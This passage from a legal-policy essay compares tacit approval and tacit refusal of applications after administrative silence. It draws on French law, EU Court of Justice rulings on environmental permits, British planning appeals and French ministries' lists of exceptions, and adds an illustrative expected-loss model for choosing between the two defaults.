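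Accounts of the decision do not make clear whether Articles 8 and 9 survived. The CNGTC names Articles 23 and 27 among those struck down. The Corte costituzionale's *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2026-903 DC del 21 maggio 2026* (2026), a note by the research service of Italy's constitutional court, adds Article 37 and part of Article 35. Neither source gives a full list or mentions Articles 8 and 9. Those two articles were added to the original bill, which exposed them to the Council's objection. But they concern dealings between businesses and the administration, which were central to the bill, so a link to it would not be hard to find.

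Whether Article 9 is in force makes no difference yet for certificates and publication, because its changes were to start 18 months after promulgation, which would be 26 November 2027. Until then, a sports club with a tacit approval has to rely on the older rules. Article 8 contained no such delay, so a business owner who has asked for a valuation needs to know now whether it is in force.

### A shorter period and a public notice

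The deputies Ceccoli, Bazin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Amendement n° 1826* to shorten the two months to 40 days. They thought this would still give officials enough time while sparing citizens a long period of uncertainty. The Assembly rejected the amendment.

A shorter period would help applicants whose files would otherwise wait until the deadline, and those whom an office could have answered sooner. But some files that are now examined would no longer be, because an office that now reaches a decision on day 50 would have to work faster with the same staff or let the request through. Ceccoli and colleagues gave no figures on how many decisions fall between day 40 and the end of the second month, so their claim that 40 days would be enough is hard to assess.

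The Assembly did adopt a duty to announce tacit approvals. *Amendement n° 1108* (Ozenne, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) would have given an authority 15 days from the end of the two-month period to publish a notice on its website or by other means. The notice would have included the applicant's request, the date it was tacitly approved, and how and by when others could challenge the approval. Ozenne and colleagues argued that people could not use their right to challenge decisions they had no means of discovering.

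The duty would have gone further than the existing rule, which covers only requests whose express approval would need publicity. In the sports club case, the neighbour would have learned by mid-June of the accreditation and of his deadline for going to court. Publication would also have forced the authority to review what it had approved by silence, perhaps in time to withdraw a mistake. But the office would have needed to know that the two months had expired, so one that had lost the application in March would have been unlikely to publish the approval in June.

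The publication duty was still in the bill, as Article 3 ter B, when the Assembly passed its version on 17 June 2025. It was no longer in the text that both houses passed in April 2026, after the joint committee negotiated a compromise. The Constitutional Council therefore did not rule on it, and France still has no general duty to announce approvals by silence.

In *Article additionnel après l'article 23*, other members (Blin, Corneloup and colleagues) proposed a separate article under which two months' silence would mean approval in farming matters. Article L. 231-1 already makes that the general rule, so the proposal would make a difference only where an exception or one of the conditions keeps farmers from benefiting. It does not list the exceptions it would override, so a court would have to decide whether it applied to, for example, a permit with environmental risks.

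The 2026 law also created a council to assess how new rules affect businesses. The council has five weeks to give its opinion on a draft, but the prime minister can shorten this to 15 days for a bill, or three days in an emergency. If the council does not reply in time, the law treats its opinion as favourable, according to the CNGTC.

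## The case for refusal by default

A permit requirement forbids an activity until an official has checked it. Tacit approval lifts the ban when the deadline passes, even if nobody has opened the file, so silence can authorise something the law forbids. Tacit refusal keeps the ban in place until an official has checked the application. Most of the case for refusal by default follows from this difference.

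The difference matters less where the law asks only for a declaration. Desprairies explains in *O silencio positivo no dereito francés*, a 2016 study that broadly favours the French reversal, that a declaration concerns something the person is already free to do, whereas an authorisation system prohibits the activity without approval and provides for a check beforehand.

French law allows silence to approve a file that nobody could properly have examined. Desprairies writes that if an authority does not ask for a missing document before the two months run out, its silence still grants the request. If the office had never asked the sports club for its statutes, the club would have gained its accreditation on 10 May without any official having seen them. Article 13 of the Services Directive prevents this by starting the review period only when the file is complete. French authorities also have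 just four months to withdraw an unlawful approval, after which an unnoticed mistake can become permanent.

An undeserved accreditation for a sports club does little damage, but wrongly allowing a factory to discharge waste near an aquifer could pollute groundwater that the authority may not be able to clean. If the authority delays a good application, it can still approve it later. Even if bad applications are rare, the harm from one polluted water supply could outweigh the harm from delaying many good ones.

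Tacit refusal also leaves the next step to the applicant, who knows about the application, rather than to a neighbour who may never hear of it. Respondents told ACA-Europe that, in the British examples of tacit approval, the applicant receives no confirmation and third parties have only the remedies they would have against an express decision.

### How two silences produced a permit in Belgium

EU law rules out tacit approval for some polluting activities. The broadest ruling is the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2001), case C-230/00, on environmental permits in Flanders and Wallonia. If the first-level authority did not decide on an application, the application counted as refused, but if the second-level authority did not decide either, it counted as approved. A firm could therefore get a permit to run a waste site without a decision from either authority.

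The European Commission argued that this system broke five directives. Four require prior authorisation, respectively for waste, discharges of dangerous substances into surface water, discharges into groundwater, and air pollution from industrial plants. The fifth requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects before an authority consents to them.

The Flemish government defended its system in letters to the Commission before the case reached court. It said that tacit permits were few and confined to a limited field, and that every authority knew what its silence would mean and therefore examined each application thoroughly. In court, Belgium did not dispute the failure and only pointed to new rules that the two regions were preparing.

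The Court relied on two of its earlier judgments. In case C-131/88 against Germany (1991), it had held that the groundwater directive requires "an express measure, either prohibition or authorisation" after each investigation. In *Linster* (2000), it had said that the fifth directive's essential aim was to have projects assessed before anyone consented to them. The Court concluded that all five directives require national authorities to examine every application individually and are incompatible with tacit authorisation. The Commission had also cited case C-360/87, a 1991 judgment against Italy, which it said had already found tacit authorisation incompatible with the groundwater directive.

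That directive makes the reasoning easiest to follow. Its recitals, in Lexploria's copy, allow a discharge to be authorised only after a survey of the receiving environment. According to IEEP (2022), an environmental policy institute, authorities also had to monitor the groundwater, grant permits only for a limited period and review them every four years. If silence counted as approval, a discharge could be permitted without a survey, and the permit would have no end date.

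The step from a duty to examine to a ban on silent approval is less obvious than the Court's few paragraphs suggest. An authority could read a file, find nothing wrong and let the deadline pass, which is roughly what Flanders said its officials did. But nobody outside the office could tell that file from an unopened one, and an authority that had examined it could write a short approval with little extra work. Belgium did not contest the case, so the Court didn't have to address these points, and its judgment settles the law on the five directives without testing the best defence of the Flemish system.

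It also supports tacit refusal less than it first appears to. An authority that refuses by silence may not have examined the application either. If silence at the second level had counted as refusal, the waste site would have stayed closed. But the 1991 judgment against Germany requires an express decision, whether approval or refusal, on a discharge into groundwater, so the authority would probably still have been in breach. On this reading, tacit refusal protects the groundwater while the applicant waits for the decision the authority owes her.

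Belgium was slow to comply. In July 2003, two years after the judgment, the Commission sent a further formal warning (Agence Europe, 2003). Wallonia had taken corrective measures but Flanders had adopted none, according to the Commission's announcement, *Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming*. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, said in the announcement that citizens could expect authorities to give "proper and express consideration" to activities that might affect them. If Belgium still did not comply, the Commission could ask the Court to impose a financial penalty.

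### Fish farms and the limits that silence cannot set

France tried a milder system in 2006. Two decrees that July allowed freshwater fish farms producing up to 20 tonnes a year to operate after filing a declaration, without an authorisation. The prefect had two months from a complete declaration to object, and could also limit the particular farm's discharges. If the prefect did nothing, the farm could start work. The decrees were meant to simplify procedures and make better use of the staff who monitored pollution.

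An association for the protection of rivers challenged the decrees before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the European Court of Justice. In *Association nationale pour la protection des eaux et rivières* (2008), the European court ruled against the French scheme. Waste from fish farms contains ammonia and nitrites, and the EU's directive on dangerous substances in water required every discharge liable to contain such substances to have prior authorisation that set emission standards.

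The Court found that silence could not meet this requirement because an authority had to examine each planned discharge, including the actual state of the water that would receive it. A tacit authorisation also could not specify the emission standards.

The second reason holds even if an official has read the file carefully. How much ammonia a fish farm may safely release depends on what is already in the river, so someone has to work out a limit. If silence counts as approval, the farm can open, but it will have no such limit. A legislature could try to fill this gap by treating the amounts in the application as the limits. The fish farmer would then be setting his own limit, much as a French business owner could set her own valuation if the tax authority did not reply.

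Under the judgment, governments also gain little by renaming a scheme. The Court would have accepted a declaratory scheme only if it required the authority to make a decision equivalent to a prior authorisation for every discharge.

France's argument about staff still has some merit. An official who spends a day on a small trout farm cannot spend that day inspecting a chemical plant. The Court did not weigh these two uses of an official's time, because the directive made no exception for low-polluting farms.

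The legislators could set a general limit in advance, and to some extent they did. The Water Framework Directive, whose provisions were to replace the older ones in December 2013, also accepts registration under general binding rules that lay down emission controls. Under such rules, a farm can start without an individual decision and still have a limit to obey. This works only where a general limit is strict enough for the vulnerable rivers without being absurdly strict for the others.

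### What French lawyers objected to

The French critics of the 2013 reversal were defending an old rule. A law of 17 July 1900 extended the decree of 1864, so that anyone who had waited four months for a decision could treat the request as rejected and appeal to the Conseil d'État. This refusal was a legal fiction, since it applied even if no official had considered the request.

Tacit refusal and tacit approval both treat an authority's silence as a decision it never made. Tacit refusal lets the applicant go to court, where a judge can examine her case, whereas tacit approval gives her a right against the authority before anyone has examined it, sometimes to her neighbours' detriment.

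Desprairies says that lawyers trained in the older tradition regarded the reversal as heresy, and he lists seven critical articles published between 2013 and 2015. One critic, Seiller, wrote in 2014 that attempts to simplify administrative law went together with haste, poor workmanship and eventually dismay. He added in his title that the exceptions, fortunately, defeated the rule. In their own titles, Derosier described the new rule as very rarely applicable, and Pauliat asked whether it was a trompe l'œil, a painted illusion.

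These complaints are in tension, because if silence rarely counts as approval, the rule cannot authorise many dangerous things. The critics might reply that people then have to cope with a confusing new rule and gain little from it. The government's own figures gave this reply some support. In October 2014, according to Desprairies, the government counted 2,400 procedures in which silence still meant refusal and 1,200 in which it meant approval. Delaunay, in *Administrative Law / Droit administratif*, a review of French law in 2013, likewise thought the reversal mattered more as a change of principle than for its practical effect.

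Ministries were confused too. On 30 December 2015 the Conseil d'État annulled two decrees challenged by the national body of industrial property attorneys. One listed two procedures as exceptions the government was making at its own discretion, although the statute already excluded them from tacit approval. The other set a six-month review period without showing that the procedure was complex enough to justify it.

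Desprairies accepts that the exceptions create legal uncertainty, especially for applicants, and expected them to produce a lot of litigation. He still rejects the charge of heresy, because he sees the reversal as part of a long movement to strengthen people's rights against officials, and because Germany, Italy and Spain had adopted forms of tacit approval before France. Those precedents answer the complaint that the rule was alien to European administrative law, but not the objection about unread files, since other countries have them too.

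French constitutional law gives neither default a clear advantage. The code excludes tacit approval where it would be incompatible with constitutional freedoms and principles, but some freedoms are incompatible with a prior check. On 16 July 1971 the Constitutional Council struck down a bill that could have made new associations wait for a court to check them before gaining legal capacity. It held that freedom of association ruled out prior intervention by a public authority. Refusal by default would restrict such a freedom even more, since officials could stop an unwelcome group from forming by ignoring its papers.

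### How a British planning refusal works

British planning law is a good test of tacit refusal because the applicant does not have to start in court. Suppose a baker asks her local council for permission to build a larger kitchen, and the council misses its deadline. Section 78(5) of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 treats its silence as a refusal so that she can appeal. According to the British respondents to ACA-Europe, she does not have to do anything first to establish the refusal, though she might have to produce a copy of her application.

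She appeals to the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, just as she would if the council had sent her a refusal. But because there is no decision letter, her time for appealing runs from the end of the council's review period. Northern Ireland has a similar rule, but appeals there go to a planning appeals commission.

If the minister turns the applicant down, she can ask a court to review that decision, but not the council's silence. The court therefore always reviews an actual decision and does not have to guess why an official failed to answer. In France, by contrast, an applicant can take a silent refusal straight to an administrative judge, who may be the first person to give the file serious attention.

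The British and Belgian systems both treated the first authority's silence as a refusal and provided a second level of decision. A Belgian firm could still obtain its permit if the second level was silent too, whereas the baker needs explicit approval. Until she gets it, the kitchen stays unbuilt, so her neighbour does not have to watch for a tacit permit or rush to challenge one.

This arrangement depends on the minister answering quickly, because a slow appeal would only move the delay from the town hall to a government department. British courts can order a public body to decide promptly, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can investigate delay by central departments. But the ombudsman's main remedy is a report with recommendations, which will not help a baker whose lease is about to expire.

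### What tacit refusal costs the applicant

Even under the British system, the baker is expected to appeal because somebody else missed a deadline. Since a refusal by silence comes without reasons, she may also spend months defending a part of the design that nobody objected to.

Tacit approval deals with this problem better. To prevent it, an authority has to refuse expressly and in time, and Desprairies notes that under French law it must give adequate reasons. Under tacit refusal, an authority can block an application, at least for a while, by doing nothing.

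Waiting also hurts some applicants more than others. A supermarket chain can pay a lawyer and open a few months late, but the baker may give up even though she has a good case. If she does, her case won't appear in court statistics.

The most serious objection to tacit refusal is probably that it gives the authority a reason not to answer. Each unanswered file saves it work, and only applicants who appeal cause it any trouble. If the authority is too small for its caseload, the permit requirement can turn into a ban on everyone who cannot afford to appeal. Tacit approval at least puts pressure on the authority to answer, as Portelli argued in 2013.

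But pressure to answer does not guarantee a good answer. In the 2017 article *Consequences of administrative silence in public administration*, Batalli repeats a warning that agencies are more likely to make arbitrary decisions when they cut short their deliberations to meet a deadline. Desprairies thinks French authorities might prefer to refuse a request expressly and check its merits later, rather than let it be approved by default. The applicant would then receive reasons, but from an official who mainly wanted to prevent tacit approval. She would still be better off than with silence, but not by as much as supporters of tacit approval hope.

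The applicant's complaint is strongest where a court is her only recourse and a bad approval would do little harm. It does not justify letting an unexamined factory discharge into groundwater, because her loss from delay is mostly financial and the state could repay it. Desprairies lists three ways states have responded to official passivity: measures to make the administration act, the legal fiction of approval, and liability for the administration. If a late authority had to compensate successful applicants, it would have a reason to answer, and nobody would have to treat an unread file as approved. The payments would need to be large enough for the authority to notice and come from its own budget.

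## The exceptions for health, safety and the environment

A factory that opens without being checked could contaminate a town's drinking water, which is a more serious harm than customers losing their deposits to an unchecked travel agency. A legislature can set the default according to how much harm a wrong approval could do, usually by making tacit approval the general rule and excepting requests that could cause serious damage if approved without review.

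The exceptions are an imperfect guide to that principle, because ministries often draft them for their own procedures. A ministry worried about missing a deadline can avoid the problem by having the procedure exempted. France offers the best evidence of how far exceptions depend on what is at stake, because its government had to set a default for thousands of procedures soon after the 2013 law.

### The grounds in French law

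Article L. 231-4 of the French code contains the conditions that keep grants, appeals and officials' own careers out of tacit approval. It also makes silence a refusal where tacit approval would be incompatible with any of these:

- France's international and European obligations
- national security
- constitutional freedoms and principles
- public order

The government must issue a decree listing the procedures concerned. Portelli and Sueur give refugee status as an example of the exception for international obligations, and permission to own a weapon as an example of the one for public order. They trace the exception for constitutional freedoms to a 1995 decision of the Constitutional Council, which held that silence could not count as approval for certain decisions because of the risk to individual liberty.

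The four grounds cover health and the environment only indirectly, although both are named among the EU's overriding reasons relating to the public interest. Public order in French law includes public safety and public health, and the EU's directives on water and waste count as European obligations.

All four grounds concern what could go wrong if silence meant approval, and none covers the harm a wrong refusal could do. For a refugee, that harm can be far greater than a shopkeeper's lost rent. Portelli and Sueur say only that nobody thought it conceivable to grant refugee status just because officials had done nothing. A tacit refusal at least gives the refugee a decision to challenge, but he may be in danger while he does so.

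Article L. 231-5 gives the government a looser power to exclude tacit approval by decree. It can do so because of the subject of certain decisions or "pour des motifs de bonne administration" (for reasons of good administration), as quoted by Café pédagogique, a French education news site. The government used this power for the registration of boats and for changes to the course of a student with a disability. Portelli told his committee that he found the phrase "good administration" vague. He and Sueur wanted every ministry to review its exceptions and cut these in particular.

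The looser ground does require a more formal procedure. The Conseil d'État, as the government's legal adviser, must examine the decree, and the council of ministers must adopt it. This may deter a ministry from excepting one minor procedure, but it is less of a deterrent when a single decree excepts dozens. A later bill in the Sénat would have removed one of the legal bases for exceptions by decree. Its sponsors called tacit approval a virtuous system weakened by the very large number of such exceptions, but the law committee did not adopt the bill.

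The government can also keep the default and lengthen the period for a complex procedure. Under tacit approval, this gives officials more time to read the file. Under tacit refusal, it makes the applicant wait longer before going to court.

One ministry has published how often it relied on each kind of ground. In November 2014 the deputy Lionel Tardy, in *Question écrite n° 69497*, asked the agriculture minister how many of his procedures silence would still refuse. The minister counted 98:

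| Reason for keeping tacit refusal | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Incompatible with a norm that ranks above statute, which covers the four grounds in Article L. 231-4 | 28 |
| Subject of the decision, or good administration | 38 |
| Incompatible with a special statute or a directly applicable EU regulation | 32 |

Nearly two-fifths of the ministry's exceptions rest on grounds that do not require it to show any danger. Some of the 38 may concern real hazards, but the ministry did not have to say so. The ministry regarded the 32 in the last row as outside the general rule, so they do not appear in the exception decrees. A farmer could read every decree and still expect an approval that the law does not allow.

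The breakdown also shows the limits of a general rule of approval in farming, like the one Blin and colleagues proposed. Parliament can pass an ordinary statute to override exceptions that the government made for good administration, but it cannot release France from EU law or the constitution that way. The courts would therefore probably have had to refuse to apply the rule to procedures like the 28.

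### From plutonium to scrapped cars

Many of the most hazardous procedures belong to the ecology ministry (Ministère de l'écologie, du développement durable et de l'énergie), which at the time also covered energy and transport. In August 2014 it published a draft list of exceptions, *Projet de décret relatif aux exceptions à l'application du principe*. A three-week consultation drew 70 comments, 43 of them identical, according to the ministry's summary on Vie-publique.fr, the government's public information site. The government issued the final decree on 30 October, less than two weeks before tacit approval took effect. By January 2025, 19 further decrees had amended it, according to the list of changes in *Décret n° 2014-1273 du 30/10/14 relatif aux exceptions à l'application du principe* (2014) from Ineris, France's public institute for industrial risks.

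The draft and the final decree both cite all four grounds for the whole list, without specifying which ground applies to which procedure. The table combines entries from both versions with some that Portelli and Sueur describe. The periods marked as draft may differ from those in force.

| Request | Silence means | After | Stated ground | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a protocol for moving plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20% or more | Refusal | 3 months | All four, unspecified | Ineris |
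| Approval of a vehicle to carry certain nuclear materials | Refusal | 6 months from a complete file | All four, unspecified | Ineris |
| Exceptional works in a national nature reserve | Refusal | 4 months | All four, unspecified | Ineris |
| Export of radioactive waste or spent nuclear fuel | Refusal | 6 months | All four, unspecified | Draft |
| Release of a genetically modified organism, other than for sale | Refusal | 330 days | All four, unspecified | Draft |
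| Exemption from the ban on adding radioactivity to consumer goods or building materials | Refusal | 3 years | All four, unspecified | Draft |
| Irrigation with treated urban wastewater | Refusal | 14 months from a complete file | All four, unspecified | Draft |
| A pipeline for gas, carbon dioxide or other hydrocarbons | Refusal | 24 months with a public inquiry, otherwise 9 | All four, unspecified | Draft |
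| Buying and owning a weapon | Refusal | 2 months | Public order | Portelli and Sueur |
| First approval to store, decontaminate or shred scrapped vehicles | Refusal | 18 months | Urgency or complexity, for the period | Portelli and Sueur |
| Renewal of a scrapped-vehicle approval | Approval | More than 2 months | Urgency or complexity, for the period | Portelli and Sueur |
| Renewal of permission to sell a medicine for human use | Approval | A special period | Urgency or complexity, for the period | Portelli and Sueur |

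The ministry did not match the grounds to procedures, so an outsider cannot easily check whether it had a good reason for each exception. A protocol for moving plutonium could qualify on national security alone, but the draft also listed the relocation of a fixed hide for shooting waterfowl at night, and the ground for that is hard to guess. If the ministry had named a ground for each procedure, commenters could have objected to the weak cases instead of to exceptions in general.

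The periods seem to reflect hazard as well as paperwork. For work with genetically modified organisms inside a laboratory, the ecology ministry proposed 45 days in most cases and 90 for a first approval in containment classes 3 and 4, which are for the more dangerous organisms. The period was 330 days for releasing an organism outdoors and 345 for putting one on the market. If nobody reads her file, an applicant must wait for the period to end before she has a refusal to challenge, so she waits longest where the hazard is greatest. The three-year wait for radioactive consumer goods would wear out most applicants, but few people would object if nobody sold such goods.

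Some periods changed after the consultation or in later amendments. The draft gave the authority 18 months to approve laboratories that test water, while the version that Ineris reproduces allows four months from a complete file. The period for projects to cut greenhouse gas emissions rose from four months to six. Neither document explains the changes, so the periods look more like estimates of what each office could manage than measurements of how long a review takes.

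For some shipments of nuclear material, the decree sets the authority's deadline by the planned departure date. A carrier normally has to apply at least 15 clear days before the journey starts, or three months before if part of the route is by sea or air. If the authority has not answered one clear day before the planned departure, its silence counts as a refusal. This is inconvenient for the carrier, who finds out at the last moment, but it gives the authority as much time as possible and prevents a shipment from going ahead just because the authority failed to answer.

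Refusing a request can be less cautious than granting it. A neighbour can ask the authority to impose special conditions on an industrial site that operates under a declaration. Under the draft, silence would have refused that request too, and the site would have carried on as before, to the operator's benefit and at the neighbour's risk. By contrast, when someone responsible for a nuclear activity asks to be released from his obligations, a refusal by silence keeps them in place. The cautious answer depends on whether the applicant is asking to create a risk or to reduce one, and a list that applies refusal to every hazardous subject does not make this distinction.

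A second group of decrees, including several on health, followed in November 2015. According to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2015-1450 du 10 novembre 2015 relatif aux exceptions à l'application* (2015), a summary by the Paris public hospitals, two of them cover requests that doctors, dentists, midwives, pharmacists and physiotherapists make to their professional bodies, and rely on the same four grounds. Another keeps tacit refusal for procedures of the Haute Autorité de santé, the national body that assesses medicines and the quality of care. Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Décret no 2015-1459 du 10 novembre 2015 relatif aux exceptions à l'application* (2015) made exceptions for local authorities, also on the four grounds.

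### Whole fields or single licences

Legislators can also exempt a whole field from tacit approval. Article 13 of the Services Directive does not apply to healthcare, which the European Commission put at about 7.6% of the EU's value added. Luxembourg's general law excludes fields such as waste management. The Conseil d'État suggested that France also apply tacit approval by broad areas of responsibility, but Portelli told his committee that the government had not followed this advice.

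An exception for a whole field is easier to remember than a list of procedures, and an applicant can usually tell whether she is in the waste business. But it gives every harmless request in the field the same default as the dangerous ones. Under Luxembourg's exclusion, a small firm that collects used tyres presumably has to wait for express approval, just as the operator of a toxic dump does. France could have avoided this by going procedure by procedure, but the draft also made silence a refusal for tyre collectors who had no contract with the tyre producers' collective body.

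In England, each council decides how to apply the exceptions that the services regulations allow. East Hampshire District Council rules out tacit consent where a licence could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment, and gives pet shop licences and environmental permits as examples. Other applicants can act as though their application had been approved if the council has not replied by the end of the target period and any extension.

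The *Tacit authorisation policy* of Ealing Council, in west London, gives a separate reason for each licence. It rules out tacit authorisation for a new animal boarding establishment to protect the animals, consumers and workers. The council says it must inspect the premises to make sure the management is adequate.

Ealing's reason, that an inspection is needed, is easier to check than France's list of four unspecified grounds. But it does not justify an exception by itself, because Article 9 of the Directive allows a permit only where a prior check is needed. A better argument is that dogs in a badly run kennel suffer until an inspector arrives, although the council could visit within days of noticing its mistake. Pollution from a site with no environmental permit may already be in the soil by then, yet East Hampshire puts pet shops and environmental permits in the same category.

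Ealing also warns that its list is not exhaustive and that it will review its policy. An applicant for a licence that is not on the list cannot be sure whether silence means approval, so she may not dare to start work even if the law entitles her to. A firm with shops in several districts has to look up each council's policy. Local discretion might be worth this trouble if the danger differed between districts, as it can with pollution, but that seems less likely for a kennel.

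### What the excepted matters have in common

Irreversible harm explains the clearest exceptions. Nobody can recall a genetically modified plant once it has spread to other people's fields, and cancelling a permit will not restore a drained marsh. Building permits fit this explanation particularly well. In France, silence generally grants a building permit, but the decree treats it as a refusal for certain permits in a national nature reserve. The same builder may file the same form inside and outside the reserve, but the damage from a mistake is much harder to repair inside it.

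Irreversibility doesn't explain every entry, however. Under the decree, as reproduced by Ineris, silence also means refusal when a new industrial site applies for free emission allowances. The State could in principle recover the money lost through a mistaken award, and it could also cancel a mistaken boat registration.

Nearly all the health, safety and environmental exceptions involve possible harm to third parties, but so do many procedures in which silence means approval. A bad travel agency, for example, can harm its customers. Third parties seem less able to protect themselves in the excepted matters. A customer can choose another agency or pay by credit card, whereas someone who lives above a polluted aquifer may not know that there is anything to avoid. The exceptions for good administration often don't involve harm to third parties at all. If silence meant approval for changes requested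 by a student with a disability, the university might have to adjust its timetable, but it is difficult to see whom this would harm.

French law treats a file's complexity mainly as a reason to change the deadline, not to treat silence as refusal, even though nobody can tell whether a pipeline is safe until an expert has assessed the file. Of the 144 farming procedures in which silence could mean approval in January 2015, 47 had a period other than two months, according to the minister's reply to Tardy. The minister attributed the longer periods in 27 newly added procedures to their complexity. So the government thought these files were hard enough to need more time, but did not think a missed deadline would be dangerous.

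Expertise matters more to the choice of default when an approval has to set limits, as it did for the fish farms. A similar need may partly excuse the exception for students with disabilities, since a university might have to work out which changes would help. That excuse doesn't apply if the student has already asked for something specific, such as more time in exams.

A legal duty to decide expressly is the most reliable sign of an exception, but it explains the least about why the exception exists. When the EU's Court of Justice interprets a directive as requiring an individual decision, France has to exclude tacit approval whatever its ministers think of the hazard. Legislators generally included the duty because they feared harm that would be hard to undo or because an expert had to set conditions. But the duty can remain in force after the original reason has gone, or cover small operators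 who pose little danger, such as trout farmers.

The best explanation for the stronger exceptions is probably that they cover cases where the authority cannot undo the damage and the victims cannot protect themselves. This is true of plutonium, outdoor releases of modified organisms, works in nature reserves and weapons. Neither condition holds for boats, emission allowances or the student's timetable, which supports Portelli and Sueur's demand that ministries look again at the exceptions they made for reasons of good administration.

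### Hazards that silence can still approve

Hazard alone does not settle the default, since some dangerous activities remain under tacit approval. In France, silence can renew the permission to sell a medicine or the approval of a site that handles scrapped cars, which leak oil and other fluids. Portelli and Sueur report that four months of silence can also authorise a new or larger funeral home. Germany allows tacit approval for chemical laboratories.

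The scrapped-vehicle site is an especially useful example because the default differs for the same activity. When an operator first asks for approval, 18 months of silence counts as a refusal. When she asks to renew it, silence counts as approval. The oil is just as harmful at renewal, but an official has already examined her once, so she is less likely to be unfit to run the site. She also has staff, customers and a yard full of cars by then, so a refusal by silence would harm her more than it would a newcomer.

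With medicines, treating silence as refusal could also harm third parties. An agency that fell behind with its renewals could take a drug away from patients who depend on it. The case for tacit approval of renewals depends on the earlier examination and on the authority's power to withdraw the drug if new side effects appear. It would not justify approving a new medicine by silence, because nobody would have checked whether it worked or was safe.

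Renewal by silence still has a weakness, because a renewal is meant to catch what has changed since the last examination. Tanks corrode, and careful operators can become careless. An old approval becomes less reliable as the danger grows with age. The ecology ministry's draft seems to recognise this for radioactive sources, such as those used in industrial gauges. It would have required owners to get an express decision before using a source beyond its normal life, with silence counting as refusal after six months.

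Some renewals could follow Britain's rule for sex shops, which keeps the old licence in force until the authority decides. Under it, the scrapyard operator could keep trading, but she would not get a new approval lasting several years just because an office was late. She would also have no firm date to rely on, which matters if a bank wants to see a valid permit before lending her money for a new tank.

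### A rule for choosing the default

The comparison used earlier for 100 travel agencies also works for a single unanswered file, with *q*, the chance that a full review would have refused it, in place of the share of bad applications. If *H* is again the loss from a wrong approval and *D* the loss from wrongly holding up a good application, approval is the better default when

*qH* < (1 − *q*)*D*.

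Some illustrative figures show how strongly the answer depends on *H*. Suppose that a full review would refuse 5% of applications and that wrongly holding up a good one costs €10,000:

| Loss from a wrong approval (*H*) | Expected loss if silence approves | Expected loss if silence refuses | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €2,500 | €9,500 | Approval |
| €5 million | €250,000 | €9,500 | Refusal |

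The two defaults are equally good at *H* = €190,000. Solving the same inequality for *q* gives *q* < *D*/(*H* + *D*). With a possible loss of €50,000, approval is the better default as long as a full review would refuse fewer than one file in six. With a possible loss of €5 million, that threshold falls to one in 501. For serious hazards, an authority would need to be almost certain that applications were sound before treating silence as approval.

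The rule also shows how opposite defaults for a scrapyard's first application and its renewal can be consistent. *q* is lower and *D* is higher for a renewal, both of which favour approval even though *H* stays the same. Suppose a review would refuse 10% of first applications but only 1% of renewals, and a hold-up costs a newcomer €10,000 but an established yard €100,000. Approval is then better for a first application only if *H* is below €90,000, while for a renewal the limit is €9.9 million. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for French scrapyards.

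*H* is hard to estimate where it matters most. Most wrongly approved pipelines might never leak, while one might explode beside a school. An official who had seen ten harmless mistakes would conclude that *H* was close to zero, even though the average over a thousand might be in the millions. *D* is easier to estimate, because applicants complain about delay and can produce their accounts. A ministry that relies on what it has observed will therefore tend to understate the risk of approval. This is a reason to set the default for rare and severe hazards without waiting for evidence from accidents.

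As with the travel agencies, the unanswered files may be more doubtful than the rest. To apply the rule properly, a ministry would therefore have to take a sample of the files on which its offices missed the deadline, review them in full and count how many it would have rejected.

Authorities can sometimes withdraw an approval before all the harm is done, which reduces the effective size of *H*. For a kennel or a travel agency, an inspection a month later might prevent most of the harm. With a possible loss of €5 million, however, approval is the better default only if withdrawal would prevent more than 96% of the harm. In France, the authority also has only four months to withdraw the approval, and an office that overlooked a file for two months may well overlook it for another four.

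Finally, the default affects how often authorities stay silent, but the formula compares losses only for files left unanswered. Suppose that *H* is €250,000, with *q* and *D* as before. For each unanswered file, approval does €12,500 of harm and refusal does €9,500. But if fear of tacit approval led officials to leave only 10 files in 100 unanswered, compared with 20 under tacit refusal, the total harm would be €125,000 under approval and €190,000 under refusal. Approval would then be the better rule, provided that the extra answers were as good as those the office gave before.

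The same effect would have to be very large to justify tacit approval for the worst hazards. At *H* = €5 million, silence would have to be more than 26 times rarer under tacit approval than under tacit refusal. An authority that can answer that reliably could probably also meet its deadlines without the threat of tacit approval. If it can't, rushed decisions add to the danger, because a hurried official may expressly approve a plant that a proper review would have refused.

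## Whether the rule changed what applicants receive

A French applicant benefits from the 2013 reversal only if it covers her procedure. Critics thought the exceptions left little of the rule, while supporters expected it to make officials decide faster. French ministries have published figures relevant to the critics' claim, but the best evidence on speed comes from a Dutch survey.

### How many procedures the rule covers

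In July 2015, eight months after tacit approval became the general rule for the State, Senators Portelli and Sueur put the number of State procedures at 3,600. Silence meant approval in 1,200 of them and refusal in 2,400. Before the reform, silence had meant approval in about 400, so the number had tripled, although they wrote that it had quadrupled.

Only 730 of those 1,200 procedures follow the rule that ministers announced, under which silence grants a request after two months. One example is a parent's request for a child to repeat a school year. In the other 470, the applicant has to wait longer, sometimes for a year. The two-month rule therefore applies to about one State procedure in five.

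The totals match those the government gave in October 2014, before the rule took effect, so the senators probably relied on its inventory. They also reported that officials had identified about 690 procedures run by local authorities and social security bodies, and that the government had not yet decided which of these would be exceptions to the rule.

Ministries varied widely in how long they took to answer questions about administrative silence. In November 2014 Tardy asked the ecology minister for the same figures he wanted from the agriculture minister (*Question écrite n° 69489*), and he also asked the justice minister (*Question écrite n° 69491*, 2014). Agriculture replied in two months, ecology in eight months and justice in two years.

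| Procedures | Date of the count | Silence approves | Silence refuses | Refusals based on the decision's subject or good administration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All State procedures | July 2015 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 600 (25%) | Portelli and Sueur |
| Agriculture ministry | January 2015 | 144 | 98 | 38 (39%) | Tardy |
| Ecology ministry | July 2015 | 194 | about 323 | 40 (12%) | Tardy |
| Justice ministry | November 2016 | 105 | 154 | 118 (77%) | Tardy |

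In farming, silence means approval in about 60% of the procedures counted, so the critics' complaint that the exceptions defeated the rule does not fit there, though it does fit the State as a whole. The agriculture ministry had 34 such procedures before the reform and added 110. The ecology ministry had 20 and added 174, but only 95 of the new ones follow the two-month period.

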